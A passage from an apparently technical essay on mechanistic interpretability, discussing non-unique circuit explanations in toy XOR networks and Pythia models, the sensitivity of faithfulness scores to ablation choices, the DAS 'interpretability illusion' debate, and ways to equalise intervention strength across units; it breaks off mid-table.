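Suppose both accounts place their first variable at the same site, perhaps a single neuron. This neuron would hold P under account A and R under account B. An experimenter copies the neuron's activation from a donor run into a base run. Under A, the output should be P(donor) and not Q(base). Under B, it should be R(donor) or S(base). Each cell of the table gives A's output first and B's second, with disagreements in bold.

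| Base | Donor 00 | Donor 01 | Donor 10 | Donor 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 / 0 | **1 / 0** | 1 / 1 | **1 / 0** |
| 01 | **0 / 1** | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 10 | 0 / 0 | **1 / 0** | 1 / 1 | **1 / 0** |
| 11 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | **0 / 1** | 0 / 0 |

The accounts disagree on 6 of the 16 pairs. With base 11 and donor 10, for example, A implies an output of 0, because P was already 1 and Q still blocks the output. B implies 1, because the donor's R is enough to turn the output on. Running this pair once refutes one of the accounts, at least as a claim about that neuron.

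The average score distinguishes A from B less decisively than the single run does. If the network follows A, B still has an IIA of 10/16, or 62.5 percent. Four of those ten successes come from pairs where the donor and base are the same input, so the swap changes nothing.

### When each account chooses its own site

In practice, researchers look for whichever site makes their account work, and this freedom can remove the disagreement. For example, a network could have two hidden layers. The first has three neurons, which hold P, Q and a copy of $a$. The second has two neurons. One is on when "P and not Q" is true and $a$ is 1, and the other is on when "P and not Q" is true and $a$ is 0. The output is on if either of these two neurons is on.

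"P and not Q" is true exactly when the inputs differ, so the second layer's neurons hold R and S. Both accounts then get an IIA of 100 percent:

- If someone replaces P in the first layer, the second layer receives P(donor) and not Q(base). The copy of $a$ decides which of the two neurons carries this value, but the output is the same either way, and it is the output that A implies.
- If someone replaces R in the second layer, the output is R(donor) or S(base), as B implies.

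Swaps of Q and S also work. They don't require a flexible alignment map of the kind Sutter and colleagues studied, because each variable has its own neuron.

Both accounts seem to be true of this network, which computes P and Q and then R and S. Whether such accounts are rivals is a separate question. But a researcher who had found only one of them would have a perfect score and no sign that the other existed.

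### Every circuit in a tiny network

This network was built to produce a tie, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for ties in networks not designed to contain them. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The MLP was small enough to check every possible circuit, and they searched in two directions.

In the first, they started from circuits. They ran each one with the rest of the network deleted and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Then they interpreted each circuit by assigning a logic gate to every neuron, layer by layer. An assignment was valid if each neuron's activations split cleanly into one range for 0 and another for 1, in agreement with its gate. The circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

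In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms, each a formula for XOR. They tried mapping the intermediate variables to every subset of neurons and kept the mappings with an IIA of 1. After they dropped mappings that a broader one already covered, 159 remained. Each algorithm mapped perfectly to several parts of the network.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they answer the same question in the same style but describe different algorithms, or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, most of these explanations are incompatible with one another.

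They then repeated the search on many networks, varying the number of neurons per hidden layer from two to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are underestimates, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

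Training a network on more tasks had the opposite effect. Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear trend. They had expected a fall because a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for redundant computations.

Incomplete training doesn't explain the ties. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to a much lower error, slightly fewer algorithms fitted, but the number of mappings per algorithm didn't change. Adding noise to the training inputs roughly halved the average number of perfect circuits, from 52.3 to 28.6, but the number of interpretations per circuit grew enough to raise the total from 107,000 to 285,000.

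They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its first layers had 784 inputs and 128 neurons each, and it ended in a narrow section with layers of 3, 3, 3 and 1 neurons. They searched only that last section, using its activations on real images, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the first part could continue into any of these, so if the whole network has a valid circuit, it has at least 3,209. This shows that ties still occur with real data and inside a larger network. But the section they searched was no bigger than the XOR networks, so the result is weak evidence about networks whose layers are all wide.

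*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop study, examines the same question in small MLPs trained on Boolean tasks. Wider hidden layers again led to significantly more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity correlated only weakly with circuit uniqueness. Simpler tasks led to more redundancy, with networks collapsing to one causal pathway that many circuits could represent.

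### How different are the survivors?

That last result suggests that a network with many valid circuits may not have many mechanisms. Méloux and colleagues publish examples from another XOR network that support this suspicion. The network has 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 interpretations, and they list all 24 interpretations of one circuit.

Some of the 24 interpretations differ only in the activation cutoff that separates 0 from 1. One first-layer neuron computes "not both" if the cutoff is −0.003 and "neither" if it is 0.321. Its activation is high for 00, intermediate for 01 and 10, and low for 11, so the intermediate value can fall on either side of the cutoff. A second neuron has the same ambiguity, and the two neurons swap roles in half of the interpretations.

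Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. Two of them assign different gates to a second-layer neuron, and these gates disagree only when "not both" is false and "neither" is true. This can't happen because the first condition requires the inputs to be 11 and the second requires them to be 00.

Interventions could rule out some of these interpretations. Suppose an experimenter copies the first neuron's middle value from a run on input 01 into a run on 00. If the neuron means "not both", its value was 1 and stays 1, so the output should remain 0. If it means "neither", its value drops from 1 to 0 and the output should become 1. The figure of 535.8 interpretations per circuit therefore shows how easy it is to fit recorded activations, but not how many interpretations would also predict the results of swaps like this one.

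IIA is much stricter because it requires an account to predict the results of swaps correctly. Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR on this second network, and only four had a valid mapping. All four combine "or" with "and", as account A does, and none works like account B. Two of the four differ only in that one negates the other's intermediate variables, so they imply the same result for every swap. The other two add a redundant step.

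Two first-layer neurons still tied as the location of the variable "$a$ or $b$". So in this network IIA nearly settled which algorithm to accept, but not where it was. It did worse on the first XOR network, where both formulas tried by hand had perfect mappings.

### More inputs and more interventions

A natural response to a tie is to test over a wider range of inputs. In 2026, experimenters tried this on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each, trained on noisy inputs. Several of its circuits gave the right answer on all four standard inputs.

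The experimenters first added noise to the inputs, and then tested inputs far outside the training range. For instance, they replaced (0, 1) with (0, 10), for which the answer should still be 1. The two best circuits departed from the full network in different places, but neither was clearly better. When the experimenters repeated the tests on a network trained without noise, the scores spread out more, but the rankings conflicted, with one circuit doing better under noise and another on distant inputs. Some circuits outperformed the full network under noise.

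Far from the training data, the network's behaviour is partly an accident of training, so a circuit that behaves differently there may still be a good account of how the network computes XOR. Testing circuits with equal scores on a wider range of inputs can separate them, but which one scores higher depends on the range chosen.

Interventions distinguished between the circuits a little better. When the experimenters gave neurons inside the circuits new values from their normal range, one circuit's outputs changed slightly more like the full network's. Setting the same neurons to extreme values did not help, because almost every circuit passed. This was probably because the activation function flattens out at extreme values, so the exact value stops mattering.

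The experimenters also changed neurons that the circuits left out, which shouldn't affect the answer if the circuit is a complete explanation. Both circuits passed when these neurons stayed within their normal range, but every circuit failed at extreme values, including the one the experimenters ended up preferring.

### Can simplicity decide?

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data, and researchers could do the same with circuits. This would rule out some of the candidates, including two of the four formulas that survived in the second XOR network, which contain a redundant step.

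But simplicity can't break every tie. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with one binary input $x$. Two internal nodes, $u$ and $v$, each copy $x$, and the output is "$u$ or $v$", so it always equals $x$. There are four possible circuits:

| Nodes kept | Output with the other nodes set to 0 | Output when someone also forces $u = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $u$ | $x$ | 1 |
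| $v$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| $u$ and $v$ | $x$ | 1 |

The last three circuits all reproduce the network's normal output. The simplest are $u$ alone and $v$ alone. Swapping the labels $u$ and $v$ leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must rank these two circuits equally.

The simplest circuits are also both wrong about interventions. If someone forces $u$ to 1, the real network outputs 1 whatever the input is. The circuit containing only $v$ takes no account of $u$, so it implies an output of $x$, which is wrong when $x$ is 0. Forcing $v$ to 1 refutes the circuit containing only $u$ in the same way. Only the largest circuit survives both tests, so a preference for small circuits would have thrown away the correct one. (The completeness score would also have raised the alarm, since removing either node alone does no damage.)

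In this example, it's at least clear which circuits are smaller. In general, the answer depends on what we count. If "and not" is a single gate, accounts A and B of XOR each need three gates. If only "and", "or" and "not" are available, A needs four and B needs five. If only "or" and "and not" are available, B needs three and A needs four, because A has to build "and" from two "and not" gates. The choice of gates doesn't affect what the network does. The same problem arises when we choose whether to count neurons or SAE features.

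Even with a fixed set of units, "minimal" has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four and shows how they differ using a toy network that combines five components by XOR. The strictest requires that no faithful circuit has fewer components. Weaker versions only require that certain ways of shrinking the circuit make it unfaithful. Two components with the same value cancel in an XOR, so removing both changes nothing, but removing one can change the output. A search that tries one removal at a time would therefore keep both and report the circuit as minimal, even though a smaller one is faithful.

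In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, sparsity never singled out one explanation. They also ask why one extra node should justify dismissing an entirely different explanation. I also see no obvious reason for a trained network to use the simplest mechanism available. Simplicity is a good reason to prefer one account for teaching or further work, but much weaker evidence that the network works that way.

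### Stating the questions first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical model of the network. (The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon.) Before looking for an explanation, researchers would state three things: which questions it must answer, which kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they will measure errors. An explanation $e$ then has the expected error

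$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathcal{N}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution the questions come from, $q(\mathcal{N})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that the explanation implies, and $D$ is the size of the error. The mechanism is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation minimizes $L_\mu$.

In the XOR example, suppose the network follows account A, with P at the disputed site, and an error counts as 1. If the questions are the four ordinary inputs, both accounts have an expected error of 0. If they are the 16 swaps, A still has 0 but B has $6/16 = 0.375$, which is one minus its IIA. Letting B's supporters try other sites allows more explanations, one of which may also have an error of 0. Adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations with zero error, while allowing more kinds of explanation can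 only enlarge it.

When several explanations fit equally well, researchers should therefore report all of them, or at least describe the set, instead of publishing whichever one their method returned. In the example with two copies of $x$, researchers using only normal outputs would report that either copy is enough. Adding single-node interventions would narrow the set to one circuit. We knew which interventions to add in that example, but in a large network a backup route may be active only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that expose it is still an open problem.

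The proposal also turns the comparison with untrained networks into a significance test. Researchers apply the same method to $B$ randomised copies of the network and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 20 copies matches the real network, $p$ is $1/21$, or about 0.048. One experiment used probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the language model BERT. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies at any layer.

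When two explanations both fit the trained network for good reason, this test doesn't distinguish between them. A randomised network will usually fail to compute XOR, so accounts A and B could both pass easily.

### From toy networks to language models

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models. In their experiments, larger networks had more valid explanations, but networks with more tasks had fewer. Language models are far larger and perform far more tasks, so we can't tell from the toy results which effect would be stronger.

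The most direct evidence comes from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They tested five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. The model sees a random sequence of words, then the first few words again, and has to produce the word that came next the first time. The rule is the same whichever words appear, so they could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task. They extracted three circuits for each model in each of five conditions, 75 in all, using an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

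The models appear to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, even though the circuits found for them had different connections and those for rare words tended to be larger. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped in the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Internal activations from rare-word and common-word runs were interchangeable when swapped. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came from the search.

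Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers on a task where one cue means "copy from the prompt" and another means "answer from memory". In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the tests detected the difference. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models found, as with copying, different circuits that worked across frequency bands.

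They read their results as evidence that the problem in toy models persists at this scale. I agree for circuits, because a single search returns only one of several sets of connections that perform the task, and the details of that set deserve little weight. But nothing in the results corresponds to accounts A and B of XOR, since the circuits share a core and appear to implement the same algorithm with different connections. A rival algorithm with equal scores could still exist, because nobody can search a model of this size exhaustively.

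The way researchers evaluate circuits can hide even this variation. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections, which is the test they recommend. They also suggest running the search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

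Copying is also a simple task, and the workshop study found more redundant circuits for simple tasks, so harder tasks might have fewer. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test differences between token positions or between features inside a component, and leave open whether circuits made of SAE or transcoder features would vary as much.

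## Whether altering the network distorts the ranking

A circuit can't run by itself because its components need input from the rest of the network. To score a circuit, an experimenter has to replace the signals from everything outside it, so the score describes a partly altered network. Interchange interventions also create internal states that ordinary inputs may never produce. Researchers disagree about whether rankings based on these scores reflect only how well each account describes the unaltered network, or also how well it fits the alteration.

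### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind every faithfulness score. The experimenter decides how finely to divide the network into units, whether to replace a component's whole output or single connections, what replacement values to use, and which token positions to alter. The experimenter also decides whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. No two of seven earlier circuit studies made the same six choices.

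Miller and colleagues then rescored the published IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small. Its discoverers had mean-ablated whole heads at particular token positions and reported that the circuit recovered 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Ablating single connections instead of whole heads raised the score, in one version to a median well over 100 percent. Ablating at every token position lowered it, as did resampling instead of mean ablation. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one.

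One example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is known. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One attention head needs only positional information from the input, which is the same whatever the characters are. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the correct circuit under resampling leaves out the connection that carries it. Zero ablation erases the information, so the connection has to be included in the correct circuit for that method. Earlier researchers had searched this model with resampling but graded the results against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three of their search methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues graded against the resampling circuit, all three methods were perfect.

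They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. On IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include everything that makes the model produce the right name, including whatever makes it produce a name at all. Mean ablation takes the need for a name as given, so the circuit only has to include what picks the name. If two circuits swap ranks when the ablation changes, each may be better for a different task.

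### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that some of these reversals are mistakes. Substitute signals change the conditions in which the circuit's own components compute, an effect the paper calls *context distortion*. A circuit may score well because it tolerates those conditions.

Suppose circuits A and B have the same number of connections. Circuit A computes the right answer but multiplies it by the output of a component outside the circuit, which is always 1. Circuit B doesn't need that component, but its cruder method recovers only 60 percent of the logit difference. Under resampling, the component's output is still 1, so A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6. Under zero ablation, the output is set to 0, so A scores 0 and B still scores 0.6.

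To see how often such reversals happen, Geng and colleagues used four tasks with published circuits:

- IOI;
- Greater-Than, where the model completes a range such as "from 1741 to 17" with a later year;
- completing Python documentation strings;
- forming acronyms.

They added ten tasks from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. For each task, they made alternatives to the reference circuit by replacing some of its parts with the same number from outside it, from a single part up to 75 percent of the circuit. All the circuits in a comparison are the same size, so size can't explain differences in score.

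Each circuit got two scores. The faithfulness score $F$ is the negative KL divergence between the intact model's output and the circuit's, averaged over 100 validation prompts, and it was computed separately under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation. The held-out score $Q$ uses 100 different test prompts and measures how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, including the model's mistakes. (On Greater-Than, it measures how often the circuit gives a later year.) $Q$ always uses resampling, with three donors for each prompt. The score *misranks* a pair of circuits, $B$ and $W$, when

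$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

For example, suppose $B$ agrees with the model on 95 percent of the test answers and $W$ on 90 percent, but $W$ has the lower KL divergence on the validation prompts. Anyone choosing by faithfulness would then pick $W$, the worse circuit.

The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among the edited circuits. The numbers in brackets are the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, from following the score in those pairs.

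| Task | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1 (2.8) | 24.7 (6.3) | 19.5 (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4 (1.2) | 6.2 (1.1) | 53.4 (25.5) |
| Docstrings | 5.6 (1.5) | 12.7 (3.6) | 18.6 (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8 (4.0) | 20.2 (15.7) | 33.8 (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, the zero-ablation score did worse than a coin toss, which would misrank at most half of the pairs. But zero ablation isn't always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published IOI circuit with edited alternatives, mean ablation misranked 33.9 percent of the pairs and zero ablation only 3.9 percent.

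They also compared circuits found by four search methods: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC (which tests connections one at a time) and Edge-SP (which learns which connections to keep). Each method ran with 30 random seeds per task, and every comparison was between two circuits from the same method. On the four tasks with published circuits, faithfulness under resampling misranked 13.2 percent of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9 percent for EAP, 20.6 percent for ACDC and 24.4 percent for EAP-IG. Replacing KL divergence with a logit difference or a probability difference barely changed the overall misranking rate.

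These rates are higher than for the edited circuits, but each misranking matters less. The average loss in $Q$ was between 0.9 and 2.0 points, and on a task with one answer per prompt, a point is three answers out of 300. Circuits from a good search method tend to be about equally good, so a new set of test prompts might reverse some of these pairs. Resampling can also lead to larger losses. Among the edited circuits for the same four tasks, 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs had a loss of at least 5 points.

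### Putting the original signals back

The rates don't show that context distortion is the cause. KL divergence and answer agreement can give different results without it, because a small shift in probability can change the answer when two words are nearly tied, while a large shift elsewhere can leave it unchanged.

Geng and colleagues tested the proposed cause on 100 pairs of circuits, almost half of which included the reference circuit. The circuits in each pair differed in $Q$ by at least 0.5 points, and faithfulness misranked them on both the validation and the test prompts. Half of the cases came from resampling, a quarter from mean ablation and a quarter from zero ablation. For each prompt, they recorded the signals that the excluded connections carry in the intact model, then reran the circuits with some of these signals in place of the substitutes. They didn't change the circuits,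 the prompts or the order by $Q$, so if the better circuit now scored higher, the substitute signals must have contributed to the misranking. In the invented example, restoring the excluded component's constant 1 under zero ablation would raise circuit A's score from 0 to 1.0 and put it ahead of B again.

They grouped the excluded connections by the component that receives them and tried restoring random sets of groups, with ten attempts at each of five sizes. A case counted as reversed only if a set that corrected the order on the validation prompts also corrected it on the test prompts. This happened in 96 of the 100 cases, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 percent of the groups was enough, which typically meant restoring 17 connections into one component.

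This is strong evidence that the substitute signals affect which circuit ranks higher, but weaker evidence that restoring signals makes rankings more accurate in general. Each case allowed up to 50 attempts and needed only one success. Every case also began with a wrong ranking, so the experiment can't show how often the same restorations would spoil a correct one. Geng and colleagues warn that a restored signal may supply information the circuit wouldn't compute on its own. This problem is most serious when they restore 80 percent of the groups, because much of the intact network's computation is then helping both circuits.

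### The standard is also an altered network

$Q$ also comes from an altered network, because it uses resampling. This matters most for the jump from 4.4 to 53.4 percent on Greater-Than. Miller and colleagues would point out that zero ablation and resampling involve different tasks, so the zero-ablation score may perform badly here because it was designed for a different task. If $Q$ had used zero ablation, the zero-ablation score would presumably have looked better and the resampling score worse. The jump shows that the two alterations rank circuits differently, but not which ranking is closer to the ordinary network.

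The resampling figures avoid this problem because $F$ and $Q$ use the same kind of alteration. They support the more modest claim that the usual score ranks the worse of two edited circuits higher in about 4 to 8 percent of pairs on these tasks. Some of those errors probably come from using different prompts and measures of agreement.

The docstring task gives another reason not to treat $Q$ as neutral. The published circuit gives the intact model's answer on only 34 percent of the test prompts, and circuits from three of the four search methods do slightly better on average. The researchers who found the published circuit had tested it the opposite way, by copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one. That test lets the correct signal travel through connections outside the circuit, which may explain part of the difference in results. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that $Q$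 measures behaviour, not whether a circuit has the right mechanism, and that nobody knows how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

The study also provides little direct evidence about comparisons between accounts that use different units, because it only compares circuits of the same kind. These circuits consist of connections or, for acronyms, whole attention heads. Ablating neurons or SAE features also changes what the remaining units receive, so similar reversals seem likely, but their frequency is unknown. An account in neurons and one in SAE features may also disturb the network by different amounts, so comparing them would require matching the strength of the interventions.

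### Opening a route the model doesn't use

An earlier paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), showed that a swap in a subspace, such as one that DAS learns, can send a signal through a normally inactive route and so change the output exactly as an account implies.

For example, suppose a model has to choose between two names. Its main route gives a score of −1 when the first name is right and +1 when the second is. A layer outside this route has two activations. Later parts of the network don't use the first activation, although it happens to track which name is right. They add the second to the score, but it is 0 on every ordinary input.

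1. The base sentence calls for the first name. The layer's activations are $(-2, 0)$, and the total score is $-1 + 0 = -1$.
2. The donor sentence calls for the second name, and its activations are $(2, 0)$.
3. An experimenter swaps only the direction $(1,1)$. The difference between donor and base is $(4,0)$, and its part along that direction is $(2,2)$.
4. The patched activations are $(-2,0) + (2,2) = (0,2)$. The layer now adds 2, and the total is $-1 + 2 = +1$.

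The model switches to the second name, as it should if it used the layer to choose the name. But copying the donor's whole activation, $(2,0)$, would leave the score at −1, and so would copying either number by itself. The swap works because it combines a direction that varies but has no effect, which Makelov and colleagues call *disconnected*, with one that has an effect but never varies, which they call *dormant*.

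An MLP's hidden layer has many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, a matrix maps each MLP's 3,072 hidden activations to 768 numbers for the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in the IOI task. They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in the hidden activations of layer 8's MLP and, for comparison, another in the residual stream just after that layer. Earlier researchers had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table gives the percentage of the logit difference that each swap removed. At 100 percent, the two names have equal logits on average, and above 100 percent, the wrong name tends to have the higher logit.

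| Swapped part | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Only its connected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Only its disconnected part | 0 | 13.9 |
| Whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |

(For the residual stream, "connected" means that the three attention heads that copy the name can read it.)

As in the example, the learned direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly helps the model give the right answer. The residual-stream direction passes the same checks. The test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates, so overfitting to particular names doesn't explain the MLP result. Makelov and colleagues also searched for a direction in an MLP with random weights and added the change it produced to the real layer's output. The effect was even stronger than with the real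 weights, so what the layer had learned was not necessary for the effect.

### A reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that such swaps will be common but object to calling them illusions. Differences between inputs naturally spread into directions that later weights do not use, so a sensible representation may have a large disconnected part. In their view, a test that counts this part against an explanation will reject good explanations as well as bad ones.

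Wu and colleagues' example is a three-neuron network that Makelov and colleagues designed. On input $x$ the hidden activations are $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The third neuron obviously carries the signal, and the connected part of its direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping the third neuron from a run on 5 into a run on 1 raises the output from 1 to 5. Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping only the connected part raises it to 1.8, which is 20 percent of the full increase, so the correct direction fails the test.

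The result depends on the length of the vector. A standard swap uses a direction of length 1, and if we rescale the connected part to that length, the output is 5 again. But the misleading direction, $(1,1,0)$, also passes the test after rescaling, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer and every connected part points along it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40 percent of its effect and the correct one keeps only 20 percent. The test therefore can't identify the correct direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

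Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of swaps, although the model does the task correctly about 92 percent of the time. They would call this a failure to find any structure. A change in logit difference can look large even when the behaviour hasn't changed. If the preferred name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference roughly halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal, and that three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

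A second experiment, on recalling facts, has a more serious weakness. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that this training only finds a way to return the donor's answer, and that the direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two sides agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search, swaps in the residual stream after layer 8 changed the answer as predicted in 70 percent of cases, but swaps in the MLP did so in only 4 percent. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names. They also accept that a complex network can have several correct abstractions.

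Makelov and colleagues concede that there is no agreed definition of the true explanation, and that the MLP might contain two real signals that normally cancel, in which case the swap would reveal one of them. They think this is unlikely, partly because their argument predicts such directions in every MLP between two components that exchange a signal, and it would be surprising if all of those layers took part. They also concede that their three-neuron network looks different in rotated coordinates, where the misleading direction carries the signal. Their objection therefore assumes that boundaries between components such as heads and MLPs are meaningful. They still recommend using DAS in the residual stream, which every signal at a token position must pass through. Most of MIB's tests of causal variables already do this.

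The effect on the ranking should depend on what the account is meant to explain. A swap through a dormant route confirms an account that predicts only that the swap will change the answer, but it is poor evidence that the model ordinarily uses this direction to carry the order of the names. The failure of the whole-activation swap counts against that stronger claim.

### Checking a ranking against other alterations

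If one account describes the ordinary network better than another, it should stay ahead whichever kind of substitute signal researchers use. Researchers can score both accounts under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation and report whether the order changes. Arora and colleagues did part of this when they compared hidden neurons with MLP output coordinates, and the order stayed the same. If the order does change, researchers should say which task each ablation tests the accounts on before they call either one better. For a learned direction, they can also swap the whole activation and check whether the patched values ever occur on ordinary inputs.

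Even when several ablations agree, they could all favour the same wrong account, because each one alters the network. The other check is to give the intact network new inputs for which the accounts predict different answers, such as "The secretaries near the car" for subject-verb agreement. If an account ranks first under several ablations and also predicts the intact network's answers better, the alteration is unlikely to be the reason for its rank. This check can't separate pairs like the two accounts of XOR, which predict the same answers on every ordinary input, so whether ablation distorts their ranking remains in dispute.

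## Whether interventions in different units can be made comparable

The same kind of ablation can change a model's activations by different amounts in different units, so using it for every account doesn't make the tests equally severe. Suppose that removing an attention head lowers the logit difference between "have" and "has" by 1.5, while removing an SAE feature lowers it by 0.5. The head's effect is three times as large, but if the head was adding a vector of length 12 to the residual stream and the feature accounted for a vector of length 2, the feature had twice the effect per unit of length. The head's effect may be larger only because removing it changed the residual stream more.

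Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing only units of the same type. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) compares a geometric measure of each component with the effect of intervening on it, separately for attention heads and MLPs. If the two types were pooled, the measures could appear to agree just because both are larger for one type. This is sensible, but it rules out comparing explanations that use different types of unit. To compare those, researchers need a way to make interventions in different units equally strong.

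### Three ways to equalise a push

Call the vector that an intervention adds to the activations at word position $t$ its patch, $\boldsymbol{\delta}_t$. Let $R$ be a reference intervention and $A$ an alternative that we want to compare with it. We can multiply $A$'s patch by a factor $s$ chosen in one of three ways:

- **Equal total length.** One factor makes the whole patch as long as the reference: $s = \sqrt{\sum_t \|\boldsymbol{\delta}_t^R\|^2} \Big/ \sqrt{\sum_t \|\boldsymbol{\delta}_t^A\|^2}$.
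- **Equal length at each position.** Each word gets its own factor, $s_t = \|\boldsymbol{\delta}_t^R\| / \|\boldsymbol{\delta}_t^A\|$.
- **Equal change in the output.** The experimenter tries different values of $s$ until $D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_{A,s}) = D_{\text{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_R)$, where $p_0$ is the intact model's distribution over the next word and the others are the distributions after each intervention.

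For example, suppose $R$'s patch has lengths 3 and 4 at two words, for a total of $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$, and $A$'s has lengths 8 and 6, for a total of 10. Matching the total halves $A$'s lengths to 4 and 3, so $A$'s patch is still larger than $R$'s at the first word and is now smaller at the second. Matching each position instead multiplies $A$'s original lengths by 3/8 and 2/3, which makes them equal to $R$'s at both words.

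Vectors of equal length can have very different effects. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions a model uses. A random vector as long as a feature's vector therefore does less damage and is too weak a control. The paper's remedy is to adjust the random vector's length until the vector changes the output as much, on average, as the intervention under study.

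Another real feature makes a better control than a random direction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) pairs each SAE feature of interest with a baseline feature that is active on the same word of the same prompt and whose direction vector has the same length to within 5 percent. The size of the change made by ablating a feature also depends on how active the feature is, so the two ablations are equal in size only if the features' activations match too.

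### One dictionary, two sets of coefficients

*Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested these controls against one another. An SAE's encoder assigns a coefficient to each feature, but these coefficients don't necessarily give the best reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues kept the features the encoder had activated and solved for the non-negative coefficients that reconstruct the activation with the least error. The encoder's coefficients and the solved coefficients are therefore two codes for the same activation that use the same features.

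They then patched a fixed group of features from a donor sentence into a recipient, once with each code. For each feature, the patch adds the feature's direction multiplied by its donor coefficient minus its recipient coefficient. The encoder's code served as the reference. The main test patched 12 features in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Each sentence contained a distracting noun, and one sentence in each pair called for "is" while the other called for "are". The *gap* is the absolute difference between the two codes' effects on the logit difference between "is" and "are".

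Zhang and colleagues fixed the analysis of the first and third controls in advance and ran it on 304 new inputs. The reference patch switched the model's preference to the donor's verb on 175 of them. With equal total length, the alternative code failed to produce 11 of these switches and produced one on an input where the reference patch had not. With equal output KL, it produced the same verb preference as the reference patch on every input.

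The table gives the mean gap in logits, with a smaller test on "himself" and "herself" in Gemma 2 2B. The two columns weight their inputs differently, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Strength control | Agreement, Llama (304 inputs) | Gender, Gemma (24 inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal total length | 0.181 | 0.081 |
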